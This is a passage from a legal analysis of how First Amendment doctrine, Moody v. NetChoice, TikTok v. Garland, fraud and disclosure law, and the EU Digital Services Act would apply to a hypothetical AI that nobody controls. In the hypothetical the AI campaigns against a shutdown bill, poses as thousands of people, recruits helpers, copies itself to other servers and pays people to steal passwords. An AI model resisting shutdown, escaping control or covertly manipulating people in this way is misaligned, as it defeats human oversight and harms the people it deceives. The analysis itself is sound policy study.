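A week later, the official sends a third message saying that half the accounts are still active, the department is disappointed, and it is also reviewing the company's planned merger. This probably crosses the line. The official has not said that the merger depends on the accounts, but Lloyd's did not need a written threat either, and Alonso found that hints were enough. If the platform then removes the accounts, the outcome of a lawsuit also depends on whose protected speech the government suppressed. The AI probably has no rights, so the best plaintiff might be a friend who had been writing to it for weeks, or the platform itself.

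The fourth message reads, "Delete every post that repeats the AI's arguments against the shutdown bill, or we will open an investigation." This is plainly coercion, because the official uses a prosecutor's power to silence one side of a political debate. Many of those posts would come from recruits and from people who had never heard of the AI.

Some threats are lawful. In variant C, the official could warn the platform that it will face investigation if it knowingly helps the AI to hire people to steal passwords. The First Amendment does not protect offers to hire people for crimes, and Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions. But *Vullo* forbids using even a genuine violation as leverage against someone's lawful speech, so a prosecutor with a strong case over the password thefts could not offer to drop it if the platform deleted posts about the bill.

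## What platforms and AI developers may block on their own

If the Justice Department official only sends a platform the list of accounts, the company decides what to do with them. It can delete every account, even in variant A, where the AI tells no lies. The company may do this because it dislikes the AI's arguments, although Congress could not order the deletion for that reason. Friends who lose contact with the AI have no constitutional claim against a private company. Section 230 protects platforms from civil liability when they remove, in good faith, material they consider objectionable.

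Platforms would have little of this freedom if legislatures could make them carry speech they wanted to delete. Florida and Texas tried to do that with laws passed in 2021, which the Supreme Court considered in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, decided on 1 July 2024.

### The Florida and Texas laws

Florida's law covered platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users. It barred them from deleting, labelling or demoting a news organisation's posts because of their content, and from demoting posts by or about political candidates. Texas's law covered platforms with more than 50 million monthly users and barred them from blocking, removing, demoting or demonetising posts because of their viewpoint. Both laws required platforms to explain removals. Florida's required a "thorough rationale" within seven days, and Texas's let users appeal and required platforms to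 resolve the appeal within 14 days.

Texas's lawyer told the justices that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not remove only the posts that supported it. Under that rule, a platform could delete everything about the shutdown bill, but could not delete only the posts that took the AI's side. It could probably still remove the accounts on the ground that one unauthorised AI ran them, because that reason does not depend on viewpoint, though it would have to handle thousands of appeals.

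Two federal appeals courts disagreed about these laws. The Eleventh Circuit blocked most of Florida's, while the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law, reasoning that content moderation is not speech. The Supreme Court set aside both decisions without ruling on whether either law was valid. NetChoice had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a whole law rather than one use of it. To win, it had to show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. Nobody had worked out whether the laws also covered Gmail's filters, Venmo's payment feed or private messages, so the justices sent the cases back.

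### Editorial discretion

Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion still explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, because the Fifth Circuit would otherwise have repeated its mistake. She relied on older cases about compelled speech. Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from candidates it had criticised, California could not make a utility put a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes, and Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group. In each case the government was altering somebody's own expression. A shopping mall that had to let people hand out leaflets and law schools that had to host military recruiters lost their cases because they were not expressing anything.

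The majority thought a large platform's main feed was more like the parade than the mall. The company writes rules about what it will not carry, and the feed reflects them. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed in one quarter of 2021. Texas pointed out that platforms accept nearly everything, but the parade's organisers had also let in almost everyone, and the Court had protected their decision to exclude one group.

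Texas said it wanted to correct a feed that leaned against conservatives. The Supreme Court held that this purpose could not justify the law even under intermediate scrutiny, because a government may not alter private speech to produce the balance it prefers. The government may use other means, such as competition law. In the 1990s the Court had upheld a rule requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, because the rule aimed to keep those stations in business.

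*Moody* concerned laws that forced companies to carry speech, but its reasoning should also apply to laws that force them to remove it. An order to take a post off a feed changes the platform's compilation as much as an order to add one. The platform could therefore object to an order to delete the AI's lawful arguments, and its readers could object too.

The decision also makes it harder to defend a cap on how much one operator may post. The argument that an operator with thousands of accounts crowds out everybody else closely resembles an argument about balance, and Kagan repeated an older warning against restricting some speakers to enhance the relative voice of others. A government would do better to defend a cap as protection against fraud or an uncontrolled system.

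Some duties that push companies to protect users may survive. The Ninth Circuit found California's ban on dark patterns probably too vague, but the same law also requires companies to assess and reduce risks to children. According to CNA's *US appeals court voids much of injunction*, the judges in that ruling thought NetChoice was unlikely to succeed in its facial claim that the law unconstitutionally turns its members into censors. That was partly because facial challenges are hard to win. A company that California ordered to remove a particular kind of lawful post would have a better case.

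### Private messages and automated decisions

Kagan's majority opinion suggested that passing on direct messages might involve so little editorial choice that it is not expressive. The AI in the running case does most of its work in private conversations, so a messaging service's right to exclude it could be weaker than Facebook's right to keep it out of the News Feed. A messaging service can still delete the AI's accounts today. But a state might be able to pass a law like Texas's for messaging services, which would protect the AI's accounts along with everyone else's unless it made an exception.

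The other gap concerns automation. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the First Amendment protects a company that decides to exclude certain posts and builds an algorithm to find them, even if no person checks each deletion. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows users whatever it predicts they will like, and about handing the decision to an AI. Judge Conway relied on the second doubt in the Character.AI case. The majority also did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Barrett cast the fifth vote for the part of the opinion about feeds, so lower courts have taken her doubts seriously. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, reads the decision narrowly for that reason, and its *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* identifies Barrett as a possible swing vote.

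A platform that wants to remove a persuasive AI will almost certainly need software to find it. If people at the company ban undisclosed networks of AI accounts, a detector that looks for them carries out their decision. A company that tells a model to delete whatever seems manipulative has a weaker claim to free-speech protection, because the model determines what counts as manipulative.

Barrett also asked whether foreign control matters, since foreign people and companies abroad have no First Amendment rights. If executives in another country set a platform's moderation policy, the platform might have less protection against an American law overriding that policy.

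### The San Jose ruling

The most detailed test of the gap Barrett identified came from California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976). The law requires a parent's consent before companies give users they know are minors a feed based on their personal data. It also sets a default limit of one hour a day on such feeds and lets parents switch a child to a feed that ignores that data. NetChoice sued first, but in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) the Ninth Circuit mostly upheld a lower court's refusal to block the law. It reasoned that feeds differ too much for an association to argue on behalf of all its members, so Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own suits.

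On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block those three provisions before trial. He held that the companies had not shown, at this stage, that their personalised feeds "convey an expressive message or reflect human editorial judgment" (order quoted in MLex, *Meta, TikTok, Google denied injunction against Calif. social-media addiction law*, 2026).

Davila divided building a feed into two steps, as PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected* (2026) explains. First, each company filters out material that breaks its rules. He considered this expressive, because people write the rules and they reflect moral judgments. Then software ranks what is left. Meta's system estimates, among other things, how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or finish watching a video, and combines these into one score. Davila thought this step told users only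 that they might be interested, and he compared such a feed to a mirror. The engineers' decision to aim for engagement didn't change his mind, because it didn't determine what message the feed would convey.

The companies also relied on users' right to receive information. Davila answered that minors could still search for anything they wanted. That answer is weaker than it looks, because the Supreme Court held in *Lamont* that having to return a postcard was too great a burden, although Lamont was an adult. *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) similarly argues that the ruling harms minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently.

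Mike Masnick dislikes the ruling even more. The headline of his Techdirt article, *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), adds that recommending speech apparently is not. That criticism is fair but a little too broad, because Davila's reasoning covers ranking by predicted engagement, and a company that promoted posts because it agreed with them would have a much stronger claim to First Amendment protection. Masnick's stronger complaint is that courts are building a rule on a question that Barrett raised but never answered.

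EPIC (2026), which filed a brief supporting California, argues that features designed to maximise engagement have nothing to do with content. Davila borrowed its line that ranking systems evaluate "users, not messages". But a prediction that a particular girl will watch a particular video depends on the video as well as the girl. Barthold's objection, that the First Amendment protects tabloid editors even though they choose stories to attract readers, is also hard to dismiss. But an editor looks at a story and decides to print it, whereas nobody at Meta decided to show that girl that video.

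The order is preliminary. The companies have appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and later in August Davila refused to suspend the provisions during the appeal, finding that compliance would not cause irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). If his reasoning survives, platforms could lose both Section 230 and First Amendment protection for their recommendation systems, a risk that Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* (2026) describes. Some courts now treat those systems as the platform's own conduct, which Section 230 doesn't shield. Lawyers had expected the First Amendment to protect them instead, but under Davila's order it may not.

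The ruling leaves intact the platform's right to remove the AI's accounts, and it gives legislatures some room to limit the software that would show the AI's posts to the people most likely to respond. Davila's reasoning does not depend on the users being children, so a similar law covering adults might survive too. But SB 976 exempts direct private messages, so a law modelled on it would hardly affect an AI that has already made friends with users.

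### Does editorial discretion cover AI developers?

Barthold bases his comparison between AI developers and newspaper editors on *Moody*, and he relies heavily on the parade case. The parade's organisers would have had First Amendment protection even if they had let everybody march, so in his view a developer that lets its chatbot discuss almost anything is protected too.

The best reply comes from *Moody*. Kagan tied the platforms' protection to their many choices about which messages to carry, and noted that an organisation can be expressive in one function and not in another. A law school expresses itself in its classrooms but not when it lends a room to recruiters. A court could apply the same distinction to a developer's work. A company's rule that its chatbot must never ask a user to hide a friendship from their family resembles Facebook's community standards, while the answer about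 rootworms does not. Davila's two steps also support this distinction, since a language model generates text by predicting likely words, just as a feed ranks posts by predicting likely clicks. The comparison is imperfect because a model's output, unlike a ranking score, is language that people read. Readers' rights could therefore protect an answer even if the developer's do not.

That narrower right is enough to protect a developer that wants to block something. If a state required chatbots to argue any political position on request, the developer could defend its refusals as editorial choices. The right would also let the developer resist a law dictating what its chatbot must refuse to say. Barthold considers a legal "duty of care" for chatbots a duty to censor, because the product is speech, but he accepts that states may regulate an AI company's cybersecurity. Even on his view, then,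 a law requiring developers to stop a model from copying itself to outside computers should be allowed.

Governments also have some influence as customers. A July 2025 executive order requires the AI models federal agencies use to be ideologically neutral, and Barthold thinks it may be constitutional because it covers only the government's own systems. By the same logic, an agency could refuse to buy a model that fails tests for covert recruitment.

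Barthold discusses misaligned AI only in a footnote, where he calls an AI with the goal of manipulating people a speculative worry and compares it to a Bond villain secretly taking over every major newspaper. He adds that giving the government more power over AI would create a better target for such a system to capture. That is a real drawback of putting one official in charge of what every chatbot says, but not an argument against developers restraining their own models.

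A developer can retrain, filter or switch off its own AI without satisfying any First Amendment test, because the developer is private. The AI's friends have no constitutional claim against a platform for the same reason. A paying customer might sue the developer for breach of contract, but a user has a constitutional claim only if officials coerced the developer into acting. If copies of the AI are already running on other people's machines, the developer depends on cloud companies and payment firms to cut them off. Those companies are also private, so they may refuse the AI's business, though a state could regulate their reasons for refusing customers more easily than it could regulate a news feed.

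### What companies have chosen to do

Platforms have used their freedom to loosen moderation. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checking programme with notes written by users, and would aim its automatic detection mainly at illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. That September YouTube's parent company told Congress that it would give creators a chance to return if YouTube had banned them under Covid-19 and election rules that no longer applied. *Moody* protects these decisions as firmly as it protects stricter ones.

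The retreat affected rules on what people may say more than rules on how they run their accounts. Meta kept its ban on coordinated networks of fake accounts, and in May 2025 it reported removing networks that originated in China, Iran and Romania. Variant B, in which the AI poses as thousands of people, would still break that rule. But the AI's lie about hospital equipment would spread more easily once recruits repeated it under their own names, because their accounts would be real and Meta would have no professional fact-checkers in the United States to label the claim.

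OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities and barred the company from releasing any model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" on persuasion in 2024. It removed the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. After that change, a model could become far more persuasive without triggering any step in the framework.

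Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers a model that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm at scale. The AI in the running case might never reach this threshold, because it needs perhaps fifty helpers and no person is misusing it. A separate part of the framework covers misaligned models and focuses on whether a model could evade human control.

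Companies can drop voluntary controls as easily as OpenAI dropped its persuasion category. These controls also bind only the company that adopts them, so one developer's guardrails do not affect a rival's model or a model that anyone can download and modify. American free-speech law does not require a platform that finds part of the AI's network to tell other platforms.

A company may also have reasons not to block the AI. Friendly accounts that write to people every evening keep those people on the service, and if the company opposes the shutdown bill, the AI helps its cause. In variant A the platform could knowingly leave every account running, and a government that objected to the AI's arguments could not order the platform to remove the accounts.

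## Rules on identity, ownership and fraud instead of message

A government cannot close the AI's accounts in variant A because it objects to the arguments, but it can regulate who controls a service, what speakers must disclose about themselves, and how people use lies or money to get help. Courts review many of these rules more leniently than a ban on a message, provided the government can show that the message is not the real target.

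### Who controls the channel

The most useful recent precedent is the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). In 2024 Congress made it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless the President determined that a foreign adversary no longer controlled it. The app had 170 million American users, and Chinese law required its parent company, ByteDance, to assist with intelligence work. The government argued that China could use the app to collect Americans' personal data and could secretly alter what it showed them. The Court upheld the law without dissent, relying only on the data-collection argument.

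In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to a rule about corporate control, although Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought it plainly did. The Court found the law content-neutral because TikTok could not escape it by changing what it carried, and because the concern about data was unrelated to the content of any video. The law therefore faced only intermediate scrutiny. The Court deferred to Congress's prediction that China might use its access, and did not require proof that China had already done so. Congress also did not have to choose the least restrictive remedy, and it had imposed only a conditional ban, which a sale would lift.

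The second reason, covert manipulation of content, is much closer to AI persuasion. The federal appeals court in Washington had accepted it as a compelling concern, but the Supreme Court avoided the question. The Court pointed to a House report that focused mainly on data, and concluded that Congress would have passed the law because of its concerns about data alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that the Court had not endorsed the manipulation argument. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote, since publishers also decide without much explanation which stories to tell.

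A law against uncontrolled AI systems could follow the same pattern, because an AI that befriends people for weeks collects a lot of private information and nobody is accountable for what the AI does with it. But the Court stressed TikTok's scale and its exposure to a foreign adversary, and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. The government would also have a stronger case if it could show that it would have acted even if the AI were unconvincing. Legislators who focused their debate on how many minds these systems can change would give challengers evidence against that claim.

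### Foreign money in elections

Federal election law goes further and restricts people because of who they are, barring foreign citizens other than permanent residents from spending money to influence American elections. vLex's *Supreme Court Affirms Ban On Campaign Contributions And Independent Expenditures* describes the two people who challenged the ban as Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York, and a medical resident with Canadian and Israeli citizenship. Both lived in the country lawfully. According to the FEC, the election regulator, they argued that the law made core political speech a crime. A knowing and wilful violation could bring up to five years in prison.

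A three-judge federal court upheld the ban in *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (Kavanaugh, 2011). Brett Kavanaugh, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote the opinion. He relied on older cases that let governments exclude foreigners from activities that are part of democratic self-government, such as voting and serving on juries. He assumed that strict scrutiny applied and found that the law passed because the country has a compelling interest in limiting foreign influence over its political process. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012 without an opinion.

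Kavanaugh also read the ban narrowly, as covering contributions and advertisements that openly call for a candidate's election or defeat, but not foreign spending on arguments about issues. The Campaign Legal Center objects in *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* that foreign governments can therefore secretly spend millions if they avoid phrases like "vote for". The AI in the running case argues about a bill, so its messages would fall outside the ban even if the law treated it as a foreigner.

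The ban also does little to stop people from passing a message on. *Contextualizing Corruption*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, describes Americans who spread foreign-funded propaganda without knowing or caring where it came from, and calls the First Amendment a formidable barrier to containing it. People the AI recruits to spread its messages would be in much the same position.

### Is an AI without a controller like a foreigner?

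Salib's comparison between an AI and a Belgian in Belgium depends on where the speaker is. An AI might run on a computer in Ohio, but he thinks this hardly matters because the AI can copy itself to a foreign server far more easily than a person can emigrate.

*Bluman* complicates Salib's theory. Foreigners living in the United States normally have speech rights, yet Bluman lived in New York and lost. Salib acknowledges that his account based on geography conflicts with the reading of *Bluman* by Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who argued in 2021 that the First Amendment should not protect machine-made speech. If the decision depends on who belongs to the political community, it fits an AI rather well, since an AI cannot vote or hold office wherever its servers are.

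The comparison is weaker for the government's reasons. In *TikTok* and *Bluman*, the government was worried about other countries' influence, and courts are used to deferring to it on foreign affairs, but an AI acting alone has no country behind it. Being foreign also removes only the speaker's own rights. The Supreme Court accepted that an effective ban on TikTok would burden its American users' expression, and the AI's friends could make a similar claim about their conversations. So the comparison helps explain why the AI could not sue, but it does not settle what the government may do to the people who talk to it.

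### Identity checks and anonymous speech

A government could try to keep AI out by making every account holder prove who they are, but this would conflict with a long-standing right to speak anonymously. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a proposed school tax. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on anonymous campaign literature, although Ohio argued that the ban helped to prevent fraud and libel.

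*Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002) is closer to the AI's method of starting private conversations with strangers. An Ohio village required people to register for a permit before going door to door to promote a cause. The village said this prevented fraud, but the Court said that fraud might justify requiring permits for people selling things or collecting money, but not for religious or political visitors. By that reasoning, an identity check on accounts that ask strangers for money would be easier to defend than one on everyone who starts a conversation.

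The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check law in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), but for a reason that does not extend to political speech. The law requires commercial websites to confirm that visitors are adults, using government identification or transaction records, if more than a third of the material on the site is sexual and harmful to minors. States may already keep this material from children, and the majority reasoned that this power includes ordinary ways of enforcing it, such as requiring proof of age, as shops do. Adults therefore had no right to avoid the check, and the law faced only intermediate scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the Court had applied a stricter test to a federal law in 2004.

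The state may not keep political argument from part of the audience. The majority conceded in a footnote that when speech is fully protected, a burden on it faces the same scrutiny as a ban. A law requiring identification before anyone could discuss the shutdown bill would therefore face strict scrutiny. An identity check on all accounts, whatever they discussed, might count as content-neutral, but it would still have to avoid burdening much more speech than necessary. It would also end anonymity for millions of people to find several thousand accounts.

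The danger is that courts will expand the category of speech that made *Paxton* possible. FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* criticises the Court for newly referring to "partially protected speech". If courts put AI output in that category, Branum's fear that everyone would have to prove they are human would become much more realistic.

The law on age checks for social media is unsettled. One federal court had struck down Arkansas's law under strict scrutiny and another had blocked Mississippi's before the Texas ruling gave both states a new argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Traps Itself in Muddy First Amendment Standards*. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the case continued, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

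### AI labels and bot notices

Labelling requires less disclosure than an identity check, because an account can be labelled as an AI without revealing who runs it. A rule requiring labels still compels speech, so courts normally apply strict scrutiny to it.

The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require such ads to mention those costs. Under *Zauderer*, a government may make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and does not unduly burden the business.

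*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) limited that exception. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. Unlicensed centres had to say in their advertisements that they had no medical licence. The Court ruled against both requirements. The first notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own, and abortion is a controversial subject. The second was factual, but California had shown only a hypothetical risk of confusion, and a notice in large type and several languages could drown out a short advertisement.

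A notice telling customers that a commercial chatbot is an AI should pass *Zauderer*, since it states an undisputed fact about the product. A warning about the product's dangers is harder to defend. The appeals court that upheld Texas's age check rejected the health warnings required by the same law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. This is a problem for defenders, because notices like Orchinik and Rand's seem to protect people better than bare AI labels do. A court might accept wording as mild as theirs as factual, but it would probably find a warning like "this system may be manipulating you" too controversial.

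*Zauderer* mostly governs commercial speech, and it does not clearly extend to political messages. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* cites *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social-media companies publish reports on their moderation of controversial topics. FIRE also opposed a Washington bill, HB 1170, that would have made large AI providers embed a hidden marker in the images, video and audio their systems produced. It argued that the bill addressed no particular harm, and that people would trust unmarked fakes more because they would assume anything made with AI carried a marker. This is a good objection to labelling everything, but a much weaker one to requiring an AI to identify itself when it asks someone for money.

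*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) supports the narrower rule. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past collections had reached the charities. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement but said the state could make fundraisers disclose that they were professionals. A notice that the fundraiser is an AI resembles the disclosure the Court said it would allow.

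A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. The law would not cover variant B when it seeks only letters to legislators. It also applies only to a person who uses a bot, and no person is using the AI in the running case.

### Impersonation, hiring and bribery

Whether impersonation is illegal depends partly on whom the liar pretends to be. Pretending to be a federal official to obtain something is a crime, and *Alvarez*, which protected false claims to military medals, left that law in place. California also forbids impersonating a real person online to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. If the AI in variant B uses a real nurse's name and photograph to get money, its conduct fits this description. If it invents a nurse called Anna, the government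 has to rely on fraud law.

In variant C, prosecutors can charge a recruit with stealing passwords, or attempting to, without mentioning the AI's arguments. A conspiracy charge would be harder. Federal courts have held that a person cannot conspire with a government informant alone, because the informant does not share the criminal aim. A court might apply the same rule to an agreement with a machine, although two recruits who worked together could still conspire with each other.

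Bribery requires proof that someone offered a public official something valuable in return for an official act. If the AI persuades a friend to pay a legislative aide to delay the shutdown bill, the friend commits a crime even if all the AI's arguments were sincere. Paying members of the public to write letters is usually lawful. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring paid lobbyists to disclose who funded them, and read it as covering artificially stimulated letter campaigns. The 1995 statute that replaced that law does not cover campaigns that only urge the public to write, but *Harriss* suggests that Congress could require disclosure of paid campaigns.

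The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States at the direction of a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department and label their material. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), a case about three Canadian films on nuclear war and acid rain, the Supreme Court upheld the law's use of the term "political propaganda" for such material. A separate law makes it a crime to act under a foreign government's control without notifying the attorney general.

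These laws would apply if a foreign state had stolen the AI and was directing the people who helped it, but not if the AI was pursuing its own ends. Prosecutors have become less likely to use them because Attorney General Pam Bondi's February 2025 memorandum limited criminal charges under them to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

### The robocall precedent

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the calls. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Under that law, callers already needed a person's consent to call their mobile phone with an artificial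 voice, except in an emergency.

The robocall ban applies whatever the call says, which helps it survive First Amendment challenges. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck out an exception for calls collecting government-backed debts because the exception favoured one kind of content, but it left the rest of the ban in place.

The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million for making the calls appear to come from a local Democrat's number. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million because it had vouched for the caller's right to use that number without proper checks. Neither penalty depended on the February ruling or on what the fake Biden had said. New Hampshire's prosecutors did focus on the deception, charging Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June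 2025.

The FCC's ruling now carries less weight because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a week after the acquittal, that federal trial courts do not have to follow the agency's reading of the Act in civil cases. A judge may well still agree that a synthetic voice is artificial, since the word fits easily. The rule covers only voice calls, so an AI that types its messages does not break it.

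For an AI that nobody controls, the penalty against Lingo is a more useful precedent than the one against Kramer. There would be no person behind the AI's calls to fine, but the companies that carried them would still have their own duties.

### The three variants

| Rule | Variant A: truthful | Variant B: poses as human and lies | Variant C: pays for crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Does not apply | Applies if it poses as an official or a real person for gain | Applies only if it also impersonates someone |
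| Fraud | Does not apply | Applies once a lie obtains money or property | Applies only if it also lies to obtain them |
| Soliciting crime, or bribery | Does not apply | Applies only if it asks for something illegal | Applies |
| AI notice | It can comply and continue | It breaks the rule, if the law covers that conversation | It can comply, but the job offers remain illegal |
| Consent for AI voice calls | Does not apply to text | Does not apply to text | Does not apply to text |
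| Foreign-agent laws | Apply only if a foreign power is behind it | Same | Same |
| A ban on AI systems that nobody is responsible for | Would apply | Would apply | Would apply |

Existing law can therefore reach variant C and much of variant B. In variant A, only the kind of law in the last row could stop the AI altogether, and the United States has no general law of that kind. The other rules either don't apply to the AI or change only how it behaves. Computer-crime law covers an AI running on hacked machines, and trade-secret law may cover a stolen copy, but neither helps much when a friend willingly rents the AI a server.

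Congress could require every AI system that operates online accounts to have an identifiable person responsible for it. Like the TikTok law, the rule would be conditional, because closed accounts could reopen if a lawful operator took them over. The government would need evidence that unsupervised systems acquire money and computing power in ways that are hard to reverse, but it would not have to wait for a disaster. The rule would also have to avoid restricting the many people who lawfully run AI models on their own computers, or a court could find it much broader than necessary.

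*Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) would help the government defend such a rule. New York closed an adult bookshop because prostitution was taking place there, and the Supreme Court held that the closure did not raise a First Amendment issue, because the unlawful conduct had nothing to do with selling books. The government would argue that it was closing the AI's accounts because nobody was responsible for the AI, regardless of what it wrote. Opponents of the rule would answer that running the accounts, unlike prostitution, consisted entirely of talking to people. A court might therefore apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *TikTok*, which the rule could still survive.

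Punishing the friends would raise different problems. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), Americans wanted to teach a Kurdish group that the government had designated as terrorist how to pursue its aims peacefully through international law. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving such groups training and other support, even in the form of speech. In *Paxton*, the Court described this as the only First Amendment case in which it had held that a law triggered strict scrutiny and passed it, and attributed the result to deference on national security. The ban did not cover independent advocacy, and the Court did not suggest that Congress could apply it to domestic organisations. A law could probably bar a friend from renting the AI a server or sending it money, but not from writing to a legislator on their own initiative.

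## Systemic-risk duties under the EU Digital Services Act

American law lets a platform choose whether to delete an AI's accounts. The largest platforms have less choice in the European Union, where the *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires them to look for large-scale harms to which their services contribute and to reduce the ones they find. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties and can fine companies that neglect them.

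### The yearly cycle

The duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Online platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers every six months. The Commission designates those above the threshold as very large online platforms (VLOPs) or very large online search engines (VLOSEs), and it can rely on other evidence if a company fails to report. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company of the designation, and end only if the service's user numbers stay below the threshold for a full year. After the latest designations, in August 2026, there were 28 designated services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

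A designated company must assess its systemic risks when the duties start, at least once a year after that, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Article 34 has no general definition of a systemic risk, but it lists four kinds that every assessment must cover:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, children's rights, consumer protection and freedom of expression
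- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

The company must consider how severe and how likely each risk is. It must also examine its recommendation algorithms, moderation, advertising and use of data, and whether "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" of the service makes any risk worse. Using one AI to run several thousand accounts fits that description well.

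Under Article 35, the company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. It could redesign a feature, change its terms, hire more moderators, work with other platforms or give users more information, so the article covers diffuse defences as well as chokepoints. For example, a platform could show users a notice like the one Orchinik and Rand tested. Another suggested measure is to mark realistic fake images, audio and video, but not text, so it would not reveal an AI that communicates only in writing.

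Independent auditors check the company's compliance every year at the company's expense. If their opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will respond or why it will not follow their recommendations. It must publish its risk assessment, its measures and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report, though it may leave out confidential material. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks, and a wider group of researchers can use data that is already public on the service.

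If the Commission thinks a company has broken the rules, it must send preliminary findings and allow at least 14 days for a reply. It can then impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, and daily penalties if the company still does not comply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Article 36 adds a separate procedure for emergencies. According to European Business Review, the Commission proposed it because even a diligent platform might be unprepared for extraordinary events. In *Civil Society To EU* (April 2022), the digital-rights group Access Now and its partners warned that the draft would allow far-reaching restrictions on expression.

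The final version of the DSA's crisis mechanism is fairly narrow. The Commission can act only if a board of national regulators recommends it, and only when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. Its decision lasts up to three months, and it can extend that by up to three more. The company chooses the measures. If they don't work, the Commission can require the company to review them but cannot dictate a particular one.

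### Lawful speech under the Act

The Act creates no new category of forbidden speech. Content is illegal if it breaks another EU law or a valid law of a member state, such as a ban on child sexual abuse images or on selling counterfeit goods. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users send or store, so no authority could use the Act to make a platform read every message in search of an AI recruiter.

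Freedom of expression is among the interests at risk, so a company must treat its own excessive moderation as a possible harm. Users can complain about a removal, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. They can also take the dispute to an independent body, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. An AI that nobody controls probably could not use these procedures, since the Act gives them to people and legal entities, but a friend who had lent the AI an account could use them.

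The risk assessment also covers lawful speech. Under recital 84 of the Act's preamble, companies should look at information that is legal but contributes to a systemic risk, and pay particular attention to misleading content. One example is the AI's lie that the shutdown bill would switch off hospital equipment, which American law offers almost no way to restrict. Under the Act, a large platform would have to consider whether its feed spreads such claims, but Articles 34 and 35 would not automatically oblige it to delete them.

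The Act uses "manipulation" in two senses. Article 25 bars platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, much like the California rules on dark patterns. Article 34 refers to outsiders manipulating the service itself, for instance with fake accounts. The honest AI in variant A would not be manipulative in either sense, however persuasive it was.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

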